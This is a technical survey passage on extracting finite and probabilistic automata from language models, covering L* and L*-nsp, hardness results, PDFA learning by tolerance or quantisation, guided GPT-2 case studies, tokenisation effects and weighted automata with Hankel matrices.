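Sampling from a model gives only strings that it can generate. An experimenter has to choose the other strings, and the choice affects what the extraction finds. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) encountered this problem in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*. They prompted a large open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, for a number between 0 and 1 in scientific notation, and ran L* with random tests. Half the test strings were arbitrary sequences of digits and signs, and half were well-formed numbers. Under the model's recommended sampling settings, L* returned the empty language. The tests found no counterexample, because the model could generate fewer than 100 different strings and the tests included none of them.

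Positive examples alone are not enough either. Suppose the support is 1*, the strings made only of 1s, and the hypothesis is a DFA that accepts all binary strings. The DFA accepts every string the model generates, so no sample contradicts the hypothesis. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, trace this difficulty to E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on learners that see the strings of an unknown language one at a time and must eventually settle on the correct language. No learner can do this for the whole class of regular languages.

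Bhattamishra and colleagues add labels to the examples. At every prefix of a string, including the empty one, the labels record whether the string may end there and which symbols may follow, in the sense that some string in the language continues that way. For the string (()) in the language of brackets nested at most two deep, they are:

| Prefix | ( may follow | ) may follow | May end here |
|---|---|---|---|
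| (empty) | yes | no | yes |
| ( | yes | yes | no |
| (( | no | yes | no |
| (() | yes | yes | no |
| (()) | yes | no | yes |

A program can read all of these from the allowed sets of a language model. The truncation rule shows that a symbol is allowed next, but not that generation can finish afterwards. If generation ends with probability one, every allowed symbol can also lead to a finished string. This can fail when software also imposes a format on the output. Iturbide and colleagues limited GPT-2 to its 200 most probable tokens and to the format of a decimal between 0 and 1. With probability 0.434, generation reached a prefix after which no token was permitted.

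For 1*, the label on the empty string is enough to rule out a DFA that accepts all binary strings, because the label forbids 0 as the next symbol and the DFA allows it. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that such labels can distinguish any two different minimal DFAs, as long as the target language is not empty. The argument starts with any string z on which the hypothesis and the target disagree.

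- If z is in the target language, z is itself a positive example, and its final "may end" label exposes the hypothesis.
- If z is outside the target language but some continuation of it is inside, that longer string is a positive example. The two DFAs disagree on whether it may end at the prefix z.
- If no continuation of z is in the target language, go back to the last prefix of z that could still be completed, and complete it. The result is a positive example. At that prefix the target forbids the next symbol of z, but the hypothesis permits it, since it accepts z.

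It follows that for any limit on the number of states, some finite set of labelled positive examples singles out the target. In principle, the labels could carry much less information. With k symbols in the alphabet, the label at each prefix can take 2^(k+1) values. Charikar and colleagues show that k + 1 values are enough for any countable collection of languages, and two for infinite regular languages, if the labels are suitably designed. But someone has to design those labels for each language, whereas any language model provides next-symbol labels.

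### Two hardness results

Labels that identify a language sometimes make it quick to learn, but not always. They do for the set of binary strings of length 100 whose second bit is 1 and whose fourth bit is 0. A learner with yes-or-no labels needs a number of examples proportional to the length, but a learner with next-symbol labels needs only one, because it shows that only a 1 may follow the first bit and only a 0 may follow the third.

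Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that there is no such shortcut in general. They start from a 1994 result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant, who showed that an efficient method for learning DFAs for binary strings of a fixed length N from labelled examples would also break standard encryption schemes such as RSA. Bhattamishra and colleagues lengthen every string by one bit and define a new language that contains a string if its first N bits were in the old language or its last bit is 1. Any N bits can be completed by a final 1, so the labels are the same for every shorter prefix, showing that either symbol may follow and that the string cannot end there. The only informative label is whether a 0 may follow the first N bits, which is true exactly when those bits were in the old language. A fast learner for the new problem would therefore solve the old one. The result applies to learners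 of every kind, including neural networks trained to predict the labels, but it concerns the worst case, and particular languages may be easy to learn.

The obstacle remains even with membership queries. Consider the binary strings that end in a secret sequence of 40 bits, a language whose smallest DFA has 41 states. Any prefix can be completed by appending the secret, so either symbol may always follow, and only the "may end" labels help identify the secret. A query on a string of 100 symbols, even one that returns the labels at every prefix, tests at most 61 of about a trillion possible secrets. But if a language model has this language as its support, the first string it generates ends in the secret. The extended algorithm therefore makes use of strings generated by the model.

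### How the extended algorithm works

The algorithm, L*-nsp (for *next symbol prediction*), keeps the table and membership queries of L* but changes where counterexamples come from.

1. Sample strings from the model under the truncation rule and record the labels at every prefix.
2. Fill in the table with membership queries until it is closed, and form a hypothesis.
3. Work out the hypothesis's own labels for the sampled strings. If they all agree with the model's, stop.
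4. Otherwise, go to the first prefix u where a label differs and build an ordinary counterexample from it, in one of three ways:
   - If the "may end" labels differ, u is the counterexample.
   - If the model forbids a symbol a after u and the hypothesis permits it, search the hypothesis for the shortest suffix that leads from ua to an accepting state. The hypothesis accepts the resulting string and the model cannot generate it.
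   - If the model permits a after u and the hypothesis is in its dead state there, have the model continue ua until the string may end. The model can generate the resulting string and the hypothesis rejects it.
5. Use the counterexample to add a state and a suffix to the table, and return to step 2.

Step 5 is more efficient than adding every prefix of the counterexample, as the run of L* on (01)* did. Each state has an *access string*, the prefix that introduced it. The program replaces longer and longer prefixes of the counterexample with the access string of the state each one reaches in the hypothesis, and makes a membership query each time. The answer is the model's label for the counterexample when nothing is replaced, and the hypothesis's label when the whole string is replaced. These labels differ, so the answer changes at some step, which identifies two strings that share a state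 in the hypothesis but need separate ones. The number of queries is at most the length of the counterexample.

### A run on one bracket string

Suppose the model's support is the set of balanced bracket strings nested at most two deep, and the only sampled string is (()), with the labels in the table above. The first closed table gives two states, an accepting start state with the empty access string and a rejecting state with the access string "(". Either bracket leads from the start state to the rejecting state. From there, an opening bracket leads to the same state and a closing bracket leads back to the start state.

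The hypothesis first differs from the model at the empty prefix, where it permits a closing bracket and the model does not. After ")" the hypothesis is in its rejecting state, and a second ")" takes it to the accepting state. The counterexample is therefore "))", which the hypothesis accepts but the model cannot generate. Replacing its first symbol with the access string "(" gives "()", which the model can generate, so ")" and "(" need different states. The suffix ")" distinguishes them.

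The new table gives three states, and the hypothesis is now the DFA for brackets nested at most one deep. It sends "((" to the dead state, but the model permits another opening bracket after "(". The program therefore has the model continue from "((". Suppose the model returns "))", which makes "(())" the counterexample. The prefix "(" is its own access string, so replacing it changes nothing. Replacing "((" with ")", the access string of the dead state, gives ")))", which the model cannot generate, so "((" gets its own state. The hypothesis is now the correct four-state DFA and agrees with all 15 labels.

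Plain L* would have gone wrong on the same string. Its first hypothesis rejects "(())", and correcting this adds a state for "((". The resulting three-state machine wrongly accepts "))", but no positive example can reveal the error because the machine accepts every string in the language.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that the truncated support is a regular language whose smallest DFA has n states. L*-nsp then runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the longest string the model returns. With probability at least 1 − δ, the extracted DFA gets every label right on all but a fraction ε of the strings the model generates. Error is measured under the model's own distribution, so there is no need to choose a distribution for strings outside the support.

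The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many DFAs have at most n states, and, as with Angluin's random tests, an inaccurate one is unlikely to pass by chance. For a DFA with 86 states over eight symbols, with ε and δ both set to 0.01, the standard bound is about 313,000 sampled strings, but in the experiments a few hundred times fewer were nearly always enough.

Querying the model cannot verify the assumption that its language is regular. If the language is not regular, the table may grow without end, as in plain L*, and a request to continue a prefix may never finish. Bhattamishra and colleagues saw no unfinished requests in their runs. Whether or not the language is regular, each new state requires a suffix that separates two prefixes, so an extracted DFA that is larger than expected reflects real differences in the model's behaviour.

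### Recovering the test languages

The experiments covered 11 regular languages with 2 to 86 states: six of Tomita's seven, Parity and four bounded Dyck languages. Bhattamishra and colleagues used ordinary next-token prediction to train a transformer with eight layers and vectors of length 512 on strings from each language. For extraction, they used min-p with a fraction of 0.05 and sampled strings of length up to 80. They ran each extraction ten times per sample size. The table gives the average number of states for eight of the languages and the kind of mismatch that led to new states.

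| Language | Target states | 10 strings | 100 strings | 1,000 strings | Main source of new states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 2 types, depth 2 | 8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | Model permits a symbol, DFA forbids it |
| Dyck, 2 types, depth 4 | 32 | 21.0 | 32.0 | 32.0 | Same |
| Dyck, 3 types, depth 3 | 41 | 32.5 | 41.0 | 41.0 | Same |
| Dyck, 4 types, depth 3 | 86 | 37.4 | 85.6 | 86.0 | Same |
| Tomita 2 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Same |
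| Tomita 7 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Model forbids a symbol, DFA permits it |
| Tomita 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | "May end" labels |
| Parity | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 18.3 | "May end" labels |

The Dyck runs follow the pattern of the small example. The first table has two states. A mismatch over a forbidden bracket adds the dead state, and every later state is found by having the model continue a prefix. Parity and Tomita 5 have no dead state, so any symbol may follow any prefix, and only the "may end" labels are informative.

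To see how much the labels contribute, Bhattamishra and colleagues gave plain L* strings marked only as inside or outside the support. They drew the strings from the untruncated model so that about 0.5 percent would fall outside. L*-nsp recovered the 8-state Dyck language from about 10 examples and the 32-state and 86-state ones from about 100, while plain L* recovered none of the three from 1,000. The two methods differed little on small Tomita languages. These results show that the labels can help when nearly all examples are positive, as is usual with a generator, but plain L* might still succeed with a better search for counterexamples.

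Parity is the exception in the other direction. With 10 or 100 strings, every run returned the textbook two-state DFA, although the model was imperfect. With 1,000 strings, seven of the ten runs found a label that contradicted this DFA, and those runs ended with DFAs of about 25 states on average. Extraction from a small sample can thus miss a model's errors and return a DFA that looks perfect, much as the search for counterexamples did with Adriaensen and Maene's Parity classifiers. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains that Parity is hard to learn because the weights that compute it on long inputs lie in very steep minima of the training loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss sharply.

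### Finding errors with a product automaton

When the extracted DFA differs from the target, a *product automaton* accepts the strings on which they disagree. Each of its states is a pair of states, one from each DFA. Reading a symbol updates both states, and the pair is accepting if exactly one of them is. A breadth-first search from the starting pair finds the disagreements in order of length.

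For example, the search can compare the DFAs for brackets nested at most one deep and at most two deep. After "(", both have one bracket open. After "((", the first is in its dead state and the second has two brackets open. Two closing brackets then take the second to its accepting state, while the first stays in its dead state. The search therefore returns "(())" as the shortest string on which they differ.

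Bhattamishra and colleagues applied this to their Parity model. All 1,000 strings they sampled from it had an odd number of 1s, as they should. L*-nsp extracted a 26-state DFA from the labels of those strings in under 10 seconds. The search took another 16 seconds to list 1,000 strings on which this DFA and the two-state target disagree. Membership queries to the model confirmed that 987 of them were real errors.

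The model can generate some of these strings but should not, such as 00100000000010, which has two 1s. It should be able to generate the others but cannot, such as 0010000000000, which has only one 1. Sampling can reveal an error of the first kind only if the string is probable enough to appear, and it can never reveal one of the second kind. Even a thousand correct samples are compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3 percent. The figure of 987 in 1,000 measures how well the DFA predicts errors, not how often the model makes them.

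Partly trained models for other languages had similar faults. The support of one model for the 8-state Dyck language needed at least 189 states, and after eight complete pairs of brackets the model allowed an extra closing bracket. Longer training made the models for languages other than Parity more accurate.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a comparable gap in transformers trained on directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. The models predicted a valid next turn nearly 100 percent of the time. But the researchers also compared which continuations the models allowed after different routes to the same intersection, and after routes to different intersections. These continuations did not fit any coherent street map, and the models' navigation broke down when the researchers introduced detours. Their tests score a model against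 a known DFA, whereas L*-nsp first builds a DFA of the model and needs the target only to look for errors.

### Prompted language models

Bhattamishra and colleagues also tried two general-purpose models from Meta, with one billion and seven billion parameters. Both read and write single bytes, so each symbol of a test language is one token. The prompt described a language, gave examples and asked for another string. They restricted the output to the symbols of the language and a newline to end the string. They used top-p with p = 0.9 and extracted each DFA from 100 strings. They compared labels on 1,000 new strings, counting a string as a match only if every label was right.

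| Language (target states) | Model | States extracted | Extracted DFA matches model | Target DFA matches model | Predicted errors confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 2 (3) | 1B | 10 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| | 7B | 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | none predicted |
| Tomita 4 (4) | 1B | 7 | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| | 7B | 35 | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Tomita 7 (5) | 1B | 61 | 99.8% | 72.1% | 94.2% |
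| | 7B | 128 | 96.4% | 76.6% | 96.6% |
| Parity (2) | 1B | 31 | 99.2% | 0.0% | 91.4% |
| | 7B | 39 | 98.1% | 2.7% | 97.2% |
| Dyck, 1 type, depth 4 (6) | 1B | 53 | 94.0% | 22.9% | 83.2% |
| | 7B | 99 | 97.8% | 73.3% | 85.0% |

Fidelity is high throughout, even where the models have learned the language badly. The zeros in the fifth column overstate the errors, because a single wrong label at the empty prefix, which all strings share, is enough to produce a zero. The smaller model's DFA for Tomita 2 differs from the target on only two strings. The lower confirmation rates for the Dyck language probably have to do with string length. Most of the sampled strings were shorter than 20 symbols, and the search soon ran out of short errors and moved on to longer strings, where the DFA was less reliable. Over 90 of the first 100 predicted errors were real. With two types of bracket, fewer than 30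 percent of the larger model's strings were correct, and L*-nsp passed 1,000 states without finding a DFA that fitted the sample.

The product construction can also compare two extracted DFAs directly, without a target. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared the two models this way and found that the smaller one tends to generate strings outside the target language, while the larger one tends to miss strings that belong to it. For example, the smaller model can stop with one or two brackets still open, and the larger one cannot generate 00000, which belongs to Tomita 7.

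These findings hold for one truncation setting. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 increased the number of erroneous strings in the smaller model's DFA for Tomita 2 from two to more than 500, with no change to the model's weights.

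## Probabilistic automata learned from next-token distributions

The truncated support of a language model records which tokens can follow a prefix, but not how likely each one is. A *probabilistic deterministic finite automaton*, or PDFA, also records these probabilities. It has states and transitions like a DFA, but each state holds a probability for every symbol and for the end of the string, which sum to one, instead of accepting or rejecting. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities along its path, including the one for ending.

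A PDFA for (01)* can reuse the states A and B from the language's DFA. Suppose that in A the string ends with probability 0.5 and a 0 follows with probability 0.5, and that in B a 1 always follows. The string 0101 then has probability 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125.

### When two distributions are close enough

A transformer trained on strings from this PDFA would reproduce its probabilities only approximately. It might give the symbol 0 a probability of 0.499 at the start, 0.502 after 01 and 0.501 after 0101. If a researcher ran the Moore-machine version of L* with each distribution as a label, these three prefixes, which belong in one state, would have three different labels, and almost every longer prefix would add another. The automaton would need nearly as many states as there are prefixes.

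Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2019), in *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, met this problem in recurrent networks, whose hidden vectors can produce an unlimited number of distributions. They introduced a *tolerance* t, under which two distributions match if no symbol's probability differs between them by more than t. With a tolerance of 0.05, a probability of 0.60 matches 0.65, and 0.65 matches 0.70, but 0.60 does not match 0.70. Because the relation is not transitive, it does not sort distributions into groups, and the distribution with 0.65 could be grouped with either of the other two.

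*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) uses *quantisation* instead. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals, and two distributions match if, for every symbol, both probabilities fall in the same interval. This relation is transitive, but it separates close values that lie on opposite sides of a boundary.

| Two probabilities | Tolerance 0.05 | 10 intervals | 20 intervals |
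|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.64 | match | match | match |
| 0.60 and 0.65 | match | match | differ |
| 0.65 and 0.70 | match | differ | differ |
| 0.60 and 0.69 | differ | match | differ |
| 0.699 and 0.701 | match | differ | differ |

Values in the same interval differ by at most 1/κ, so with 20 intervals they always match within a tolerance of 0.05. The last row shows the drawback. Weiss and colleagues considered quantisation and warned that it may be too aggressive at interval edges.

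### Learning with a tolerance

The algorithm of Weiss and colleagues fills an observation table as L* does, but each entry is the probability of a suffix's last token given everything before it. It uses these conditional probabilities because whole-string probabilities shrink towards zero as strings grow, which would make all long strings look alike. Once the table is closed and consistent up to the tolerance, the algorithm groups its rows into clusters. It splits the clusters until all the rows in each one match one another and appending the same symbol to any of them leads to the same cluster.

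The algorithm recovered the exact structure of small PDFAs from recurrent networks trained on three languages that require unlimited memory of the past. These PDFAs have nine, five and four states, and extracting each took 15 to 73 seconds. The algorithm also recovered the exact structure for probabilistic versions of all seven Tomita languages.

Ten further networks, trained on data from the SPiCe sequence-prediction competition, were harder. For one with 20 symbols, a tolerance of 0.1 produced a PDFA with only one state, and its most likely next token differed from the network's 37.6 percent of the time. Halving the tolerance and removing the cutoffs for rare strings gave 152 states and reduced the disagreement to 9.3 percent. For six of the ten networks, a table of which token tends to follow the last few tokens matched the network better than the PDFA did. For one of these six, with 60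 symbols, the PDFA reached the limit of 5,000 states and disagreed with the network on 59.3 percent of predictions, compared with 28.5 percent for the table, which was much larger at 127,817 entries.

### Why the grouping should be a congruence

In *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata*, Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine (2024) attribute the difficulty with tolerances to their lack of transitivity. They use a version of the Myhill–Nerode test, which groups two prefixes together if the model's next-symbol distributions match after every continuation, including the empty one. If matching is transitive, every prefix belongs to exactly one group. Appending the same symbol to two prefixes in one group then gives two prefixes that also share a group. A grouping with this property is a *congruence*.

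The groups can serve as states because each symbol leads from a given group to exactly one group. As with DFAs, the smallest matching PDFA has one state per group and a unique structure. A version of L* finds it if there are finitely many groups.

When a learner matches distributions within a tolerance, its result can depend on an arbitrary choice of how to group them. In one of Carrasco and colleagues' examples, an automaton has one symbol, a, and three states that give it probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Reading an a leads from the first state to the second and from the second to the third. At a tolerance of 0.15, the middle distribution matches both others, but they do not match each other. If the learner groups 0.4 with 0.5, it still needs three states, because an a leads from the first state to one whose distribution is in the group, but from the second to one whose distribution is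 outside it. If it groups 0.5 with 0.6 instead, it needs only two states.

The tolerance approach does worse on a second example, in which a model assigns probability 0.4 to the token a after 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on a's, with the gaps always growing, and 0.6 after every other number. A one-state PDFA that always predicts 0.5 is within 0.15 of every prediction, but no learner that builds states by grouping matching prefixes can find it. The prefixes with 2 and 4 a's have the same distribution, but adding two a's to each gives prefixes with 4 and 6 a's, whose probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 do not match. Any other two prefixes from the list also stop matching after some continuation, so the learner would need infinitely many states.

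Whether quantisation prevents this depends on the intervals. With three intervals, 0.4 and 0.6 both fall between one third and two thirds, so the model needs only one state. With two, they fall on opposite sides of 0.5, and it needs infinitely many. If any PDFA matches the model under the chosen intervals, a congruence guarantees that the learner can find the smallest one, but a given transformer may not have such a PDFA.

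Other transitive relations can replace the intervals. Two distributions can count as matching if they have the same r most likely symbols, the same ranking of those symbols, or the same set of symbols with nonzero probability.

Because the groups do not overlap, a learner can store them in a tree instead of a table. Each branching point holds a suffix, and each leaf holds the access string of a state. To classify a new prefix, the learner appends the suffix at the root, queries the model for the next-symbol distribution, and follows the branch for that distribution's intervals. It repeats these steps with the suffix at each branching point until it reaches a leaf. On random PDFAs with up to about 300 states and two symbols, this algorithm from Mayr and colleagues was up to 60 times as fast as a tolerance-based learner modelled on that of Weiss and colleagues. The two learners differ in both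 data structure and matching rule, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the speedup. *A Congruence-based Approach to Active Automata Learning from Neural Language Models* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2023) introduced a successor, QNT, which extends the method to recurrent and transformer language models.

### Restricting the model with a guiding automaton

GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, and a PDFA over all of them would need that many transitions from every state. Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues avoid this in *Analyzing Constrained LLM through PDFA-Learning* (2024) by studying the model on a small task. They write a *guiding automaton* whose states specify which symbols may come next, and run it in step with the model. At each step, they set the probability of every forbidden symbol to zero, apply a truncation rule if there is one, and rescale the remaining probabilities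 to sum to one.

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.50 to a, 0.30 to b, 0.15 to c and 0.05 to the end of the string, and the guiding automaton forbids b. Top-2 truncation then keeps a and c and rescales their probabilities to 0.77 and 0.23. Both b and the end of the string now have probability zero.

If truncation removes the end symbol, generation may never finish. In one of Carrasco and colleagues' examples, every string starting with b stays in one state, and top-2 truncation removes the end symbol from that state, so only the 30 percent of runs that start with a ever end. Their method can still learn such a model because it compares next-symbol predictions and does not need finished strings.

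The zeros cause trouble for an ordinary learner because the combined model is defined to have a prediction after every prefix, including prefixes it can never generate. A learner that compares these predictions queries impossible strings and may create states for differences that never affect the output. Carrasco and colleagues therefore change the congruence. Two prefixes that the model can generate belong to the same class if their distributions match after every continuation possible for both, and all the impossible prefixes form a single class. Distributions can match only if they give zero probability to exactly the same symbols. Without this condition, probabilities of 0 and 0.004 would fall in the same interval when κ is 100, although a symbol with probability 0 can never appear.

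Their algorithm, Omit-Zero, changes QNT in three places:

- When it builds transitions, it queries the model only about symbols with nonzero probability and sends the rest straight to the impossible group.
- When it separates two states, it uses only suffixes that start with a symbol possible in both.
- When it tests a hypothesis against a large language model, it draws test strings by random walks through the hypothesis, which never take a transition of probability zero. It cuts a counterexample back to the first prefix at which the predictions differ.

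On random PDFAs of about 1,000 states with ten symbols, Omit-Zero was about 24 times as fast as standard QNT and about 3 times as fast as a version whose teacher flags impossible strings. Flagging these strings therefore sped up learning by a factor of about eight, and not querying them by a further factor of about three. Carrasco and colleagues chose settings that made zero probabilities very common, and models with fewer zeros would benefit less.

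### GPT-2 on gender and professions

In their first case study, Carrasco and colleagues used a guiding automaton that completes "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, such as medicine, art or engineering. They extracted a PDFA twice with top-2 truncation, changing only whether the tokenizer puts a space in front of each piece of text. The word "medicine" is a single token with the space but three tokens ("med", "ic" and "ine") without it. The probability of a multi-token symbol is the product of the probabilities GPT-2 gives to each token in turn.

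| Sentence | Space added | No space added |
|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

With the space, engineering is among the top two fields for the man but not for the woman. Without it, the reverse is true. Someone's conclusion about how GPT-2 links gender and engineering could therefore depend on which version they ran.

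The second version is probably the less natural test. The program tokenizes each symbol separately and joins the results, so without the added space the text apparently reads "trained inmedicine", which GPT-2 would rarely have seen in training. The numbers are also shares between the two fields left after truncation removed the other eight, so they do not show how likely GPT-2 was to name either field without the guide. Each PDFA may be entirely faithful to the combination of model, tokenizer, guide and truncation rule that produced it, but neither is good evidence about GPT-2's associations in general. Measuring those would require many differently worded sentences.

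### GPT-2 on random numbers

For the second case study, Carrasco and colleagues had GPT-2 generate numbers between 0 and 1 under a guide that allowed only the digits 0 to 9 after the decimal point. They extracted a PDFA using 100 intervals and a time limit of 30 seconds, then drew 10,000 numbers each from the PDFA and the guided model and compared the samples. They repeated the experiment with all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which stand for several digits, and a time limit of 300 seconds.

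| Test | Digits only: p-value | 994 tokens: p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, 10 bins | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Chi-squared, 20 bins | 0.49 | extremely small |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, values | 0.86 | extremely small |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, string lengths | 0.99 | extremely small |

The chi-squared test divides the range into bins and compares how many numbers from the two samples fall in each. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures, without bins, the largest gap between the shares of the two samples that lie below the same value. In both tests, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution.

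A very small p-value is strong evidence that the distributions differ, but a high one means only that the test did not detect a difference. A p-value of 0.99 does not mean that the distributions are 99 percent likely to be the same, or that fidelity is 99 percent. Sample size also limits what the tests can detect. In two samples of 10,000 numbers from the same distribution, the shares in a bin that holds a tenth of the numbers typically differ by about 0.4 percentage points by chance, so smaller errors would be hard to detect.

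For the digits, four tests detected no difference between the PDFA and the guided model, which is good evidence that their overall distributions are close. Carrasco and colleagues go a little further, saying that the results confirm a very accurate approximation. For the 994 tokens, the 10-bin test is too coarse. Its bins correspond to the first decimal digit, and the PDFA gets the proportions of first digits right or nearly right, but its later digits and string lengths are clearly wrong. The PDFA still did better on this test than Outlines, a library for constrained text generation, whose output differed from the guided model's with a p-value of 3 × 10⁻³³.

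The intervals may explain part of the failure. With ten digits and an end symbol, two distributions that match when using 100 intervals can differ by at most about five percentage points on any set of symbols. With 994 tokens, at most 100 can have a probability of 0.01 or more at each step, and all the others fall in the lowest interval. Two prefixes can then match even when their most likely next tokens are quite different. The time limit is another possible cause, and the experiment does not separate the two.

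### Tokens and characters

Several token sequences usually decode to the same text, as with the two versions of "medicine". A tokenizer normally produces just one of them, the *canonical* sequence, but a language model also assigns some probability to the others. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) therefore defines the probability of a character string as the total probability of all token sequences that decode to it. The product rule in the GPT-2 studies uses only one sequence per symbol.

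Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, show how much this can matter. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token " one", the next word of the proverb, a probability of 0.98. Adding a space to the end of the prompt reduces the probability of "one" to 0.0000005, because the usual token includes the space that is now already in the prompt. Similarly, GPT-2 continues the standard tokens for "Hello, worl" with "wide", giving "worlwide", although "Hello, world" is by far the most probable text that starts with those characters.

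A PDFA over tokens is therefore not a PDFA over characters. It can have separate transitions for "medicine" as one token and for "med", "ic" and "ine", and these can lead to different states with different predictions. Someone reading one character at a time cannot tell after "med" which path the automaton is on. Replacing each token with its characters generally gives a nondeterministic automaton, which has to follow several paths at once and add up their probabilities. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoided the issue by choosing models that read and write single bytes.

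Vieira and colleagues offer a more general solution. Their algorithm finds the token sequences that cover a given character string, possibly running past its end in the last token, and adds up their probabilities. Dividing the total for the string plus one more character by the total for the string alone gives the probability that this character comes next. The number of covering sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the string, but a few usually account for most of the probability. For "Hello, worl", the most probable sequence has 98.2 percent of it. An approximate version was accurate on four models with up to 14 billion parameters. It could answer a PDFA learner's queries, but each query would require running the model on several token sequences.

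### When only whole-string probabilities are available

All these learners need the model's distribution over the next symbol, but the language models in the TAYSIR competition returned only the probability of an entire string. Baumgartner and Verwer (2024), in *PDFA Distillation via String Probability Queries*, estimate next-symbol probabilities from these string probabilities. Their algorithm arranges the queried strings in a tree. At each prefix, it adds up the probabilities of the queried strings that continue with each symbol. If the total is 0.3 for strings that continue with 0 and 0.1 for those that continue with 1, it estimates that a 0 is three times as likely as a 1. It then merges two nodes of the tree if the merged automaton still predicts the probability of every queried string to within a fixed error, which they set at 0.0001.

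The sums leave out every string that the algorithm has not queried, so they can underestimate how likely the model is to reach a prefix. The algorithm may then need an ending probability greater than one to reproduce the known probability of the string that ends there. It can query longer strings until the problem disappears, or cap the value, in which case the automaton no longer reproduces that string's probability exactly.

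If generation can run forever, the probabilities of all finished strings may not determine the next-symbol distributions. Mayr and colleagues describe two PDFAs that produce only the strings ab, abab, ababab and so on. One always gives a and b the probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and the other swaps these values after the first pair. Every string has the same probability in both, because each pair contributes a factor of 0.02. This is possible because finished strings account for less than one percent of the total probability. If generation always ends, the string probabilities determine the next-symbol distribution after every prefix that can occur.

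Baumgartner and Verwer extracted PDFAs with 10 to 91 states from the ten TAYSIR language models, while the competition's winning automata had 55 to 1,412. Baumgartner and Verwer's PDFAs had higher error on all ten models. Their PDFA for the transformer had 38 states instead of 1,412, but its mean squared error was about 170 times as large.

A person could plausibly read an automaton of 38 states, but the error threshold of 0.0001 makes its fidelity hard to judge. The transformer has 33 symbols, so there are 35,937 strings of length three, and their average probability is below 0.00003, which is already less than the threshold. An automaton could assign zero probability to most longer strings and still pass. Weiss and colleagues had compared next-token probabilities to avoid this problem.

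### Newer models

Much of the more recent work learns accept-or-reject behaviour instead of probabilities. For example, Iturbide and colleagues ran L* on Qwen3 to find only which numbers the model can generate. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) does keep numerical values and gives a general translation of decoder-only transformers into automata, but the translation has exponential complexity.

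da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, use only yes-or-no answers to learn *visibly pushdown grammars*. Unlike finite automata, these can describe nesting of unlimited depth, provided that each symbol is always an opening bracket, always a closing bracket or neither. An earlier algorithm for such grammars needed access to a recurrent network's internal state. The new one tests hypotheses on randomly sampled trees, so it works on transformers too. The earlier algorithm also queried the network only on well-formed strings, and could not detect a network that wrongly accepts badly nested ones. da Silva and Yovine add such strings to the tests and use them to estimate how far the network is from having a grammar of this kind at all.

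## Weighted automata from the matrix of string values

A PDFA puts each prefix in exactly one state, so its learner has to decide which slightly different predictions count as the same. A *weighted finite automaton*, or WFA, can spread a prefix over several states at once, so its learner doesn't have to make that decision. A WFA gives every string a number, such as its probability, and linear algebra can recover the automaton from a table of these numbers.

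### Computing with a WFA

A WFA with n states consists of an initial vector of n numbers, an n × n matrix for each symbol and a final vector of n numbers. The value of a string is the initial vector times the matrices of its symbols in order, times the final vector. Eyraud and Ayache (2021), in *Distillation of weighted automata from recurrent neural networks using a spectral approach*, give this example with two states:

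```
initial = (1, 0)          final = (0, 1/4)

M_a =  1/2  1/6           M_b =   0   1/3
        0   1/4                  1/4  1/4
```

For the string ab, the initial vector times M_a is (1/2, 1/6). Multiplying by M_b gives (1/24, 5/24), and multiplying that by the final vector gives 5/96. Adding the weights of the two paths gives the same number. The path that stays in the first state on a and moves to the second on b contributes 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/4 = 4/96. The path that moves to the second state on a and stays there on b contributes 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/96.

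Here the weights leaving each state, including its final weight, sum to one, so the values are probabilities. In general, weights can be negative. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that WFAs are equivalent to one kind of recurrent network, which multiplies its hidden vector by a matrix for the current symbol at each step and applies no nonlinear function.

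### The Hankel matrix and its rank

The *Hankel matrix* of a function on strings has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each entry is the value of the joined string. The observation table of L* is a finite part of such a matrix, with "yes" and "no" as its values. For the example WFA, one corner looks like this, with every entry multiplied by 96:

| Prefix | Suffix: (empty) | Suffix: a | Suffix: b |
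|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| b | 8 | 2 | 2 |

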